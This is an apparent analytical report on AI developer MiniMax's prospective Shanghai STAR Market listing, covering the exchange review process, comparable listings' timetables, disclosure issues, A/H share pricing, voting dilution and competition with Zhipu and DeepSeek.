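CITIC submits the application through the exchange's electronic system. The application includes the prospectus, audit reports, legal opinions, the company's constitution, the shareholders' resolution and CITIC's recommendation. The exchange has five working days to check that the papers are complete. If they aren't, the five days start again when MiniMax submits the last correction.

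MiniMax must publish the prospectus on the day the exchange accepts the application. This early version can't include a price, and the company can't use it to sell shares. Within ten working days, CITIC must also submit its working papers and a copy of the prospectus marked to show the evidence behind each important statement.

The company and its advisers may consult the exchange before they apply, which would let MiniMax discuss its voting rules early. Once the exchange has accepted the application, they may not contact the reviewers until the first questions arrive.

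The review consists mainly of written questions and answers. The exchange asks for explanations, further checks or changes to the prospectus, and can send more questions if a reply is incomplete or raises a new issue. It publishes the questions and answers, so investors and competitors can read them. MiniMax can ask to withhold state or commercial secrets but must justify each request.

The exchange can consult its science and technology advisory committee on technical questions. It may well do so for MiniMax, which has to show that its technology leads internationally. The time this takes doesn't count towards the deadlines.

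### The listing committee and the CSRC

When the reviewers have no more questions, they send a report to the listing committee. Five members attend each meeting, including at least one accounting expert and one legal expert. They can question representatives of MiniMax and CITIC in person before deciding whether the company meets the conditions for issuing and listing shares and has disclosed enough information.

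If an important point is still unclear, the committee can postpone its decision once, for up to two months. It can also approve the application on condition that MiniMax adds information to the prospectus. The reviewers then check the addition, and no second meeting is needed.

The exchange then sends the application to the CSRC for registration. The CSRC relies on the exchange's opinion, but it can ask the exchange to make further inquiries if it finds a new matter that affects the conditions for the offering. If the CSRC thinks the exchange's opinion on that matter clearly lacks support, it can return the case. The CSRC's 20-working-day review period restarts when the exchange resubmits the application.

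From the day the exchange receives the application, the CSRC considers whether the applicant fits industrial policy and the purpose of the STAR Market. The exchange must also consult the CSRC during the review about any major matter without precedent.

### Pricing and the first day of trading

MiniMax can sell the shares at any time within a year of registration. On the STAR Market, underwriters normally set the price after collecting bids from professional investors. Those investors could compare their bids with MiniMax's share price in Hong Kong.

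The company must publish the final prospectus within five working days of fixing the price. That prospectus is valid for six months from its last signing before the offering. Trading usually starts within a few weeks of the sale.

Registration doesn't guarantee a listing. If a serious problem emerges before trading starts, the CSRC can cancel the registration or tell MiniMax to delay. If it cancels after investors have paid for their shares, MiniMax has to return the issue price with bank interest.

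### What stops the clock

Both regulators can suspend a case, most often for the routine reason that the accounts in the prospectus have become too old. Accounts are valid for six months after the end of the period they cover, with a possible extension of up to three months. Accounts to 30 September 2026, for example, would be valid until 31 March 2027, or until 30 June 2027 with the longest extension.

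More serious reasons for suspension include a criminal or regulatory investigation of MiniMax or its controller, and sanctions against CITIC, the lawyers or the accountants. MiniMax and CITIC can also request a suspension if they have a good reason.

After a suspension, the exchange normally resumes its count where it stopped. It restarts from zero if the updated accounts add at least one full financial year. This could happen to MiniMax if it applied early in 2027 with part-year accounts for 2026 and then failed to add the full-year accounts in time. For most causes of suspension, the exchange terminates the review if the cause is not resolved within three months.

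On-site inspections also pause the review period. The exchange selects some accepted applications for inspection and can request one when the papers raise serious doubts that the company can't explain. A company must wait six months to reapply if it withdraws after receiving notice of an inspection or if its application is rejected.

### Zhipu's progress

Zhipu's business is the most similar to MiniMax's, but Zhipu is a mainland company without a foreign parent, so it faces fewer legal questions. It has also been preparing for much longer than its one-month lead over MiniMax suggests. DoNews reported on 15 April 2025 that Zhipu had started its A-share IPO, a process that begins with tutoring.

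Zhipu first worked with the investment bank CICC and added a second securities firm, Guotai Haitong, in February 2026. By June CICC had ended its role, according to 财新网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). Some reports give a later starting date for Zhipu's tutoring, about a month before MiniMax's. That date may refer to a new filing after the change of firms, which would not necessarily have restarted the tutoring period.

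On 1 June 2026 Zhipu's board approved a plan to raise up to 15 billion yuan. Of this, 12 billion would go to general-purpose models, 2 billion to a platform that sells access to them and 1 billion to working capital, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). DoNews put the planned number of shares at 9.1 million to 38.8 million.

To raise the full 15 billion yuan by selling the maximum number of shares, Zhipu needs about 387 yuan a share, or roughly HK$445. Its Hong Kong shares traded at HK$524.5 on 16 October. The range was wide enough that the original plan could still have worked at that price, although Zhipu would have had to issue close to the maximum.

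The tutoring entered the acceptance stage on 17 June. *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”；美图推出8款AI新品* (可, 2026) calls this an important step but notes that the exchange's review and CSRC registration were still to come. Shareholders approved the plan on 22 June.

Some media then reported that Zhipu had withdrawn its tutoring filing. Zhipu denied this on 7 July and suggested that the reports were malicious, according to *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻* (可, 2026). The company cited the CSRC's website and said that all the tutoring work was complete. CICC's departure may have caused the confusion. The denial shows that the acceptance check took less than three weeks from the change of status, within the limit of 20 working days.

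Progress then appears to have slowed. On 16 October the 21st Century Business Herald, in the article carried by Eastmoney, still reported completed tutoring as Zhipu's latest step. The article mentioned neither an accepted application nor a prospectus, which would have been made public on the day of acceptance.

Zhipu may have been updating its accounts, since those for 2025 were valid only until the end of June unless extended. It may also have been waiting for a better share price. Its tutoring result is valid for 12 months, so it has until June or early July 2027 to apply. MiniMax could also wait months to apply after passing its check.

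### How long other companies took

Review times varied considerably across the red-chip precedents. The months in this table are approximate, and the last column gives the time from the exchange's acceptance of the application to the first day of trading.

| Company | Likeness to MiniMax | Application accepted | First day of trading | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| SMIC, chipmaker | Cayman company listed in Hong Kong | June 2020 | July 2020 | 1½ |
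| Moore Threads, AI chip designer | Loss-making AI business, but a mainland company | June 2025 | December 2025 | 5 |
| Hua Hong, chipmaker | Foreign-incorporated company listed in Hong Kong | November 2022 | August 2023 | 9 |
| BeiGene, drug developer | Loss-making Cayman company listed in Hong Kong | January 2021 | December 2021 | 10½ |
| InnoCare, drug developer | Loss-making Cayman company listed in Hong Kong | September 2021 | September 2022 | 12 |
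| Ninebot, scooter maker | Cayman company with weighted voting rights | April 2019 | October 2020 | 18 |
| Zhipu | Loss-making AI model developer listed in Hong Kong | None reported by mid-October 2026 | – | – |

SMIC is a poor guide to MiniMax's chances of a quick review. It is China's largest contract chipmaker, it was profitable, and it applied when American restrictions on Chinese technology had made domestic chip production a national priority. AI models also have official support, but Zhipu's pause after tutoring suggests that this support doesn't always lead to a listing within weeks.

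BeiGene and InnoCare are closer to MiniMax in their finances and legal form. Both took about a year, even though neither had weighted voting rights. Ninebot had them, but it was one of the first red-chip applicants and sold depositary receipts instead of shares. Regulators now have more experience with foreign companies, so MiniMax's review should be shorter than Ninebot's.

Moore Threads is the best evidence that the exchange can review a loss-making AI business quickly. More recently, the robot maker Unitree passed the listing committee on 1 June 2026, 财经网 reported, and its registration had taken effect by 6 July. Going from committee approval to registration therefore took at most five weeks. However, Unitree expected a profit for the first half of the year, so its reviewers didn't have to consider how it would survive continuing losses.

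### What MiniMax's prospectus would have to disclose

A prospectus that leaves more unexplained is likely to face more rounds of questions. MiniMax would have to explain why it loses money and how the losses affect its cash, research, hiring and ability to stay in business. It would also have to describe the risks of its unequal voting rights and show that the money it raises would go mainly to technology.

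**Overseas revenue.** Customers outside mainland China provided about 60% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Eastmoney, down from 73% in 2025. Based on these shares and the reported totals, overseas revenue still rose, from US$58 million in all of 2025 to about US$70 million in the first six months of 2026. Mainland revenue grew faster over the same periods, from US$21 million to about US$47 million.

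CITIC has to verify that these sales are real by tracing payments and checking customers and suppliers. That is harder for a company with many small customers abroad than for one with a few large mainland buyers. Reviewers would probably also ask how MiniMax complies with foreign rules on data, content and children.

**Technology exports.** On 23 October 2026 MiniMax announced that it had registered several recent and forthcoming models with China's commerce ministry, National Business Daily reported. It needed the registration to publish the models as open source and license them abroad. MiniMax would have to explain in its prospectus which models the registration covers and what happens when it releases others.

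China's rules on AI exports may change during the review. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and companies must register exports of them until a final list takes effect, according to "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (ChinaTalk, October 2026). The draft doesn't restrict access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026). If the final rules keep that exemption, most of MiniMax's foreign business should be able to continue. Licensing a model for use on a customer's own computers abroad is more exposed to the controls.

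**Access to chips.** American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. M4 can run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, but training a new model is more demanding than running a finished one. A useful prospectus would disclose which chips and cloud services MiniMax uses for training and for running its models, how long its contracts last, and what it would do if a supplier stopped delivering.

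MiniMax's relationship with Alibaba needs particular attention because Alibaba is a large shareholder and supplies both cloud services and chips. An applicant can't depend on related-party dealings that are clearly unfair or seriously weaken its independence. MiniMax would have to show that it pays Alibaba a fair price and could move to another supplier.

MiniMax's prospectus would have to describe the current state of the Hollywood studios' copyright lawsuit over Hailuo AI. The CSRC's measures exclude companies whose legal disputes would seriously harm their ability to stay in business.

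MiniMax estimates that damages would be at most US$75 million, which it could pay because that is about 2% of its estimated cash after the July fundraising. A court order restricting Hailuo AI might cost more in the long run, because the app is one of MiniMax's main consumer products and the same legal argument could apply to later video models. A settlement before the listing application would remove many of the questions, though MiniMax would still have to disclose the settlement's cost and any limits on the product.

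### A fast and a slow timetable for MiniMax

The estimates below start from CITIC's October report, which listed preparation for the acceptance check as the next task. The fast timetable applies if CITIC has nearly finished this work and the exchange reviews MiniMax as quickly as it reviewed Moore Threads. The slow one applies if CITIC waits for the audited 2026 accounts, MiniMax pauses after tutoring as Zhipu did, and the review takes as long as InnoCare's.

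| Step | Fast estimate | Slow estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CITIC submits the acceptance papers | Mid-December 2026 | April 2027 |
| Shanghai office completes its check | Mid-January 2027 | May 2027 |
| Shareholders approve the plan | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| Exchange accepts the application | Early February 2027 | September 2027 |
| First day of trading | Early July 2027 | September 2028 |

The fast timetable leaves almost no room for mistakes. MiniMax would need audited accounts to 30 September 2026 in time for the application, then audited full-year accounts before the September accounts expired. The lunar new year holiday in February would also interrupt the work.

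A timetable between the two seems more realistic. MiniMax could apply in April 2027 with its full 2026 accounts, so it would not have to update them early. If the review took nine months, as Hua Hong's did, trading would start in January 2028. By then the bond due in 2027 would have matured, and MiniMax could be short of cash under its current spending plans.

MiniMax's unusual combination of features is the most likely cause of delay within the review. It is a Cayman company with a Hong Kong listing, large losses and ten-vote shares, and none of the companies in the table had all four. If the exchange treated any of this as unprecedented, it would have to consult the CSRC, and that consultation has no deadline. If MiniMax were told to change its voting rules, it might need another shareholder meeting, which would probably take about three weeks if investors agreed and much longer if they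 resisted.

MiniMax's directors may also delay the listing if they consider the share price too low to sell new shares, even with the company's market value well above the lower threshold. They could wait before applying, and again for up to a year after registration.

If MiniMax replaced CITIC after applying, it would usually have to restart the exchange's process. After a rejection, it would have to wait at least six months to apply again, and the second application would need a new review. Either event could delay the first day of trading beyond the slow estimate, into 2029.

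## What a Shanghai listing would add to the Hong Kong one, and what it would cost

A Shanghai listing would give MiniMax a second group of investors to raise money from. The benefit depends on the share price. Raising a hypothetical 10 billion yuan would have increased the number of shares by about 4% in May, but by about 17% in mid-October. MiniMax has not announced how much it would raise.

Bankers and journalists have suggested other benefits, including a higher valuation and closer ties with state investors. Several of these benefits are smaller than they appear, partly because mainland investors have been able to buy the Hong Kong shares since August. The listing would also require MiniMax to follow a second set of rules for as long as it stayed listed in Shanghai.

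### New funding in yuan

A Shanghai listing would raise money in yuan, which is convenient because MiniMax has its headquarters and much of its research in Shanghai. The benefit is small, since the company can already exchange Hong Kong dollars for yuan. Yuan could also be harder to spend abroad, because China controls the movement of money across its border.

A Shanghai listing would mainly give MiniMax a second source of money. TMTPost argued that this would make later fundraising easier, since MiniMax could turn to Shanghai when its Hong Kong shares were cheap, and to Hong Kong's international investors when the mainland market was weak.

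Raising money in Hong Kong is much faster. MiniMax completed its July placing and bond within a week of announcing them, whereas the Shanghai IPO will take more than a year from the start of tutoring, even on the fast timetable. Later share sales in Shanghai would also need exchange review and CSRC registration.

A Shanghai listing would therefore be most useful when Hong Kong investors would buy MiniMax's shares only at a steep discount. At the higher spending rate estimated from the August circular, 10 billion yuan (about US$1.48 billion) would last the company about ten months. If it repaid the bond from that money first, the rest would last about four months.

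### Mainland investors can already buy the shares

MiniMax joined Stock Connect on 6 August, after six months and 20 trading days on the Hong Kong exchange, according to 中金在线's *港股异动｜Minimax高开5.5% 获纳入港股通标的证券名单* (2026). Mainland investors can now buy its Hong Kong shares through their usual brokers. They did not yet have this access in June, when Shanghai Securities News wrote that a STAR Market listing would let mainland investors price AI model companies directly.

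Demand looked strong at first. The shares rose 17.1% to close at HK$297.2 on their first day in Stock Connect, according to 香港商報's *MiniMax納入港股通首日升17.1% 收報297.2元* (2026), while the Hang Seng Index fell 1.49%.

Mainland buyers may not have caused all of that rise. MiniMax had released H3, an open-source video model, on 3 August. *MiniMax纳入港股通，今日涨超10%* (刘, 2026) reports that H3 ranked first in two video rankings and that the shares gained more than 10% on 5 August, before the change took effect. Some investors had probably bought early, since anyone could work out the likely entry date from how long MiniMax had been listed.

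The new buyers did not keep the price up for long, and by 20 October the shares had fallen as low as HK$168.3. *AH股溢价走阔 两地定价逻辑分化* (2026), a Securities Times article carried by 东方财富网 (Eastmoney), reports that mainland investors withdrew a net HK$27.95 billion from Hong Kong shares that month, the most in any month of 2026 up to then. That total doesn't show how much MiniMax stock they sold, but it does show that mainland investors can pull money out of Hong Kong.

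A Shanghai listing would bring in some new buyers. Some mainland funds can hold only A-shares, and funds that track a STAR Market index can hold only companies listed there. Other investors may prefer to avoid the exchange-rate risk of a share priced in Hong Kong dollars.

The gain among individual investors would be smaller. Stock Connect began by requiring them to hold at least 500,000 yuan in assets, the same minimum as the STAR Market's, so a Shanghai listing would not open MiniMax to most small savers. It might attract more attention from those who qualify. CNA's *China's AI IPO wave fuels retail frenzy as investors anticipate more listings* (2026) described strong interest in new AI shares at the end of July.

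### Why one company can have two share prices

A company's Shanghai shares (A-shares) and Hong Kong shares (H-shares) can trade at different prices because investors can't exchange one for the other. If they could, traders would buy the cheaper share, exchange it and sell it in the other city until the gap had almost gone. An investor who thinks the Shanghai price is too high can buy in Hong Kong instead, but can't deliver those shares to a buyer in Shanghai.

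MiniMax's shares would probably work the same way. The company has not announced any arrangement for moving shares between Hong Kong and Shanghai, although both listings would be for shares in the same Cayman parent.

Each price therefore depends on who is buying in that market. Bi Mengran, a fund researcher quoted in the Securities Times article, said international institutions dominate Hong Kong, where a stronger dollar or higher American interest rates push valuations down. These institutions compare a Chinese technology company with its rivals worldwide and are wary of high prices and uncertain results. Mainland investors respond more to government policy and will pay more for expected growth. Trading is also thinner in Hong Kong, so sales of the same size can move prices further than on the mainland.

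A widely used index of the price gap stood at 129.58 on 6 November, meaning A-shares cost 29.58% more on average than the same companies' Hong Kong shares. It had reached 134.26 on 27 October, its highest level in nearly 17 months.

Some companies' shares cost more in Hong Kong than on the mainland. About 200 companies had shares in both markets in July (东方财富网, *硬科技龙头为何能摘掉H股“折价标签”*, 2026). On 5 June, seven companies' shares were more expensive in Hong Kong, according to Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报, *全球资本重构中国核心资产定价逻辑 硬科技H股对A股溢价频现*, 2026). The best-known example is CATL, the battery maker. On 1 December its Hong Kong share closed at HK$329, or about 275 yuan, while its mainland share cost 220 yuan, according to a computer-compiled daily price table (中金在线, *智通AH统计*, 2026).

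The table below gives the mainland price relative to the Hong Kong price for three companies. A minus sign means the mainland share was cheaper.

| Company | 5 June | 6 November | 1 December |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CATL, batteries | −34.85% | −21.94% | −19.90% |
| WuXi AppTec, drug research services | – | −11.41% | −6.94% |
| GigaDevice, memory chips | −22.42% | Cheaper on the mainland | +8.67% |

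In six months, GigaDevice's mainland shares went from more than a fifth cheaper than its Hong Kong shares to almost a tenth more expensive. The price gap today is therefore a weak guide to what MiniMax's would be at the end of 2027.

SMIC, Hua Hong and BeiGene would be closer comparisons, because all three listed in Hong Kong as foreign-incorporated companies before listing in Shanghai. They are not in the December table, which shows only the ten highest premiums (291% or more) and the ten lowest (20% or less). If its compilers track the three companies, each one's Shanghai shares were between 20% and 291% more expensive than its Hong Kong shares. But the compilers may leave them out, because their Hong Kong shares are not strictly H-shares.

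### Would Shanghai value MiniMax more highly?

Investment bankers told Shanghai Securities News in June that the A-share market values good AI companies more highly than Hong Kong does. The average premium of A-shares over Hong Kong shares supports their view, and so do the conditions under which A-shares usually trade at a discount instead.

Huang Lichong, president of the investment firm Huisheng International Capital, listed those conditions in the newspaper's article on Hong Kong premiums. He said that for its shares to be more expensive in Hong Kong than on the mainland, a company must be an outright leader in China or the world, in a business that foreign investors understand. It must also have customers abroad or a place in global supply chains, few shares available in Hong Kong, and a mainland price that does not yet fully reflect how rare the company is. Huang thought companies with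 unstable profits would find it hard to earn such a premium.

MiniMax has the foreign customers, but it has never made a profit and all its tradable shares are in Hong Kong. After a Shanghai IPO, the mainland shares would be the scarce ones, making up about 15% of the company in the 10 billion yuan example at the mid-October price. That suggests MiniMax would be more likely to trade at a premium in Shanghai than at a discount.

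A premium would help MiniMax only if buyers paid it in the IPO. If the company sold its new shares at the Hong Kong price and they rose 30% on the first day, the IPO buyers would make the gain and MiniMax would receive nothing extra. Underwriters can try to set a higher issue price to capture the premium, but professional investors who can see the Hong Kong price have a reason to bid low.

To raise 10 billion yuan at the mid-October price, MiniMax would need to increase its share count by about 17%. If it sold at the average premium of 29.58%, it would need an increase of only about 13%, and each existing share would gain about 3.5% in value. With a discount like CATL's, the increase would be about 21%, and existing holders would lose value.

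TMTPost also expected the mainland price to act as a steadier second "anchor" for the company's value, but October's price movements are evidence against this. The A-share premium widened because Hong Kong shares fell much further than A-shares. Among 49 technology manufacturers listed in both markets, it grew by an average of 16.6 percentage points, so their mainland prices did not stop their Hong Kong prices from falling. MiniMax's present shareholders would own Hong Kong shares, so they could not sell at the Shanghai price even if it were higher.

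### State and industrial investors

The bankers also pointed to the long-term money in the A-share market, which comes from the national social security fund, state-backed industry funds and industrial companies. Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, expected listings by MiniMax and Zhipu to help link Chinese AI developers with Chinese investors and suppliers.

Companies can find such investors without listing in Shanghai. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou AI developer, was still private when it raised about 51 billion yuan in June. According to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026), Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan, CATL and its related investors about 5 billion, and a national AI investment fund about 980 million. MiniMax has had Alibaba and Tencent as shareholders since before its Hong Kong IPO. It also adapted M4 to Huawei and Alibaba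 chips without a mainland listing.

One practical benefit of a Shanghai IPO is that a company can reserve part of the offering for chosen "strategic" investors. DeepSeek bought into two listings this way through one of its funds, investing about 175 million yuan in the memory chip maker CXMT and 141 million in the robot maker Unitree, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026). MiniMax could use a reserved portion to bring in a chip supplier or a large customer.

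The amounts invested would probably be small compared with MiniMax's spending, and a stake does not oblige the investor to supply chips or sign a contract. If a supplier became a large shareholder, its contracts with MiniMax could also need extra scrutiny, as Alibaba's cloud contracts already do because Alibaba owns part of the company.

### Customers and staff

According to Liu's June report, one aim of the listing is wider brand recognition. That could help MiniMax win business from large mainland companies, which may feel safer buying from a supplier that the CSRC supervises. It would probably matter less to customers abroad, who provided about 60% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

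MiniMax was also winning customers quickly without a Shanghai listing. China Daily reported at the start of June that the company had more than 1 million business and developer customers, five times as many as six months earlier. Price and quality probably explain that growth better than where its shares trade.

TMTPost thought the listing would give MiniMax more ways to reward employees. But employees' shares already have a public price because of the Hong Kong listing. At the end of October MiniMax could still issue up to 15,310,465 shares under its staff incentive plan, worth about HK$2.0 billion at the 3 December price. The fall in the share price since May matters much more to employees than a second place to trade.

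The benefit would be greater for a private company such as DeepSeek, whose staff can't sell their shares on an exchange. 智通财经 reported in September that DeepSeek had lost researchers to ByteDance and Xiaomi.

### What a 10 billion yuan issue would do to shares and votes

The number of new shares is the amount raised divided by the issue price. The examples below assume that MiniMax sells one-vote shares at the Hong Kong price, with one Hong Kong dollar worth 0.87 yuan. At the mid-October price of about HK$190, or 165 yuan, MiniMax would have to issue about 60.6 million shares to raise 10 billion yuan.

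Class B shares have ten votes each, so their part of the total vote is

10*B* / (10*B* + *A* + *N*)

where *B* is the number of Class B shares, *A* the number of existing Class A shares and *N* the number of new shares. *B* is 81.1 million throughout. *A* was 232.5 million in May and 271.4 million at the end of October, after the July placing.

| Share price | New shares | Increase in total shares | Class B votes before | Class B votes after |
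|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HK$840 (29 May) | 13.7 million | 4.4% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| HK$190 (mid-October) | 60.6 million | 17.2% | 74.9% | 71.0% |
| HK$132.6 (3 December) | 86.7 million | 24.6% | 74.9% | 69.4% |

These results depend heavily on the share price. At HK$178, which MiniMax's shares reached late in the morning of 4 December, the increase would be about 18% instead of 25%. The exchange rate matters less. The December price table implies a rate of about 0.835 yuan per Hong Kong dollar, which would raise the number of new shares by about 4% in each case.

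Selling new shares at the market price would reduce existing holders' percentage stake in MiniMax but not the value of their shares, because the company would receive the cash.

Yan Junjie would remain in control. In the October example, Yan's votes would fall from about 69% to 65%, still far above the simple majority needed for ordinary resolutions. MiniMax would have to issue about 410 million new shares, more than its current total, before Yan's votes fell to 50%. The new Shanghai investors would own about 15% of the company but have only 5% of the votes.

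The share issue would reduce Yan's voting power more on the five matters where every share has one vote, such as changes to the company's constitution, from about 22% to 19%. The founders together would still hold well over the 10% stake that the STAR Market requires of holders of special voting shares.

At a low share price, MiniMax could also need to issue more shares than its authorised limit allows. At the end of October, it could issue another 122.0 million Class A shares under that limit. After reserving the most that the bond and the staff plan could require, it would have 87.3 million left, barely more than the 86.7 million in the 3 December example. At the 2 December price of about HK$111, the issue would have needed about 104 million shares, so shareholders would first have had to raise the limit.

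### The costs of a second listing

MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO cost about HK$247 million in fees, or 4.5% of the money it raised, while the July placing cost only about 1%. At those rates, raising 10 billion yuan would cost about 450 million yuan through an IPO and 100 million through a placing. Fees are usually a smaller percentage of a larger IPO, so 450 million is probably too high, but a Shanghai IPO would still be expensive for a single round of fundraising.

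The continuing work of complying with two exchanges' rules may cost MiniMax more than the IPO. Companies listed in Shanghai publish results every quarter, whereas Hong Kong requires only half-year and annual results. MiniMax would have to report its losses four times a year, and its finance staff and EY would have more accounts to prepare and check.

The company would also have to release important news in both cities at the same time, although their trading hours and holidays differ. Where the two exchanges' rules differed, MiniMax would usually need to follow the stricter one or obtain an exemption. Its contracts with Alibaba, for example, would come under both Hong Kong's rules on connected transactions and Shanghai's rules on related parties.

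A Shanghai IPO would commit MiniMax to spending the money it raised on the projects in its prospectus. Mainland companies normally keep IPO money in a dedicated bank account, which the sponsor helps to monitor, and need shareholder approval to use the money for something else.

Such limits protect investors but are a poor fit for AI research. If MiniMax had committed a large sum to video models in a prospectus, it might have had to ask shareholders before prioritizing text models this year. MiniMax could reduce the problem by defining its projects broadly, but the exchange might then ask for more detail.

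Strategic investors in a mainland IPO generally have to hold their shares for at least a year. If MiniMax lists while it is still making losses, STAR Market rules also bar its controlling shareholders, directors and senior managers from selling shares they held before the Shanghai IPO until the company makes a profit or three full financial years have passed after listing, whichever comes first. After those three years, controlling shareholders may sell limited amounts even if the company is still unprofitable. Other current shareholders would lose little because their shares would still trade in Hong Kong.

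A Shanghai listing would take up management time. Yan runs both the company and its research, and so has to take part in tutoring, help answer the exchange's questions and meet investors while directing the next model. The company is small, so few other senior people can share the work. This time doesn't appear in any account, but a delayed model could hurt the company more than the listing fees.

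### DeepSeek and the competition for mainland money

MiniMax would not be the only AI developer asking mainland investors for money. Zhipu already plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan, and DeepSeek could ask for much more.

On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, MiniMax's securities firm, to prepare a STAR Market IPO. Two people familiar with the plan said DeepSeek aimed to begin the process in 2026, according to TechNode's summary of the report, *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). DeepSeek had not decided on the timing, how much to raise or the valuation.

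金融界 reported that the 21st Century Business Herald had confirmed the news through its own source the same day. CITIC had started due diligence on DeepSeek, but the two companies had not signed a tutoring agreement. DeepSeek was therefore at an earlier stage than MiniMax was on 29 May.

Those reports are the latest firm evidence on the plan. Even if DeepSeek had signed and filed on 10 September, the usual three-month minimum for tutoring would not end until 10 December. But if tutoring and acceptance took four months and the exchange worked as fast as it did for Moore Threads, DeepSeek could still start trading in the summer of 2027, before MiniMax's more likely date around the end of that year.

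DeepSeek is also valued far higher than MiniMax. In September it was close to completing a second private round of 50 billion yuan, at a valuation of 500 billion yuan before the new money. MiniMax was worth about 58 billion yuan in mid-October. If DeepSeek sold shares worth 5% of a 550 billion yuan valuation, it would raise 27.5 billion yuan, almost three times the amount in the MiniMax example.

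Investors could buy both DeepSeek and MiniMax. A successful DeepSeek listing could bring more money into AI shares and give analysts a mainland price to compare with MiniMax's. But a fund that limits how much it puts into one industry might buy DeepSeek and have little room left for MiniMax, a smaller company with a falling share price. If MiniMax listed after DeepSeek, it would also lose some of the scarcity that could support a premium in Shanghai.

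DeepSeek's two private funding rounds total about 100 billion yuan, so it can wait for a good market before listing, while MiniMax has a bond to repay in 2027.

CITIC may sell both companies' shares to many of the same funds, which would give it a reason to keep the two offerings apart. There is no sign so far that its work for DeepSeek has slowed its work for MiniMax. CITIC's progress report in October, a month after the news about DeepSeek, still listed preparing MiniMax for acceptance as the next task.
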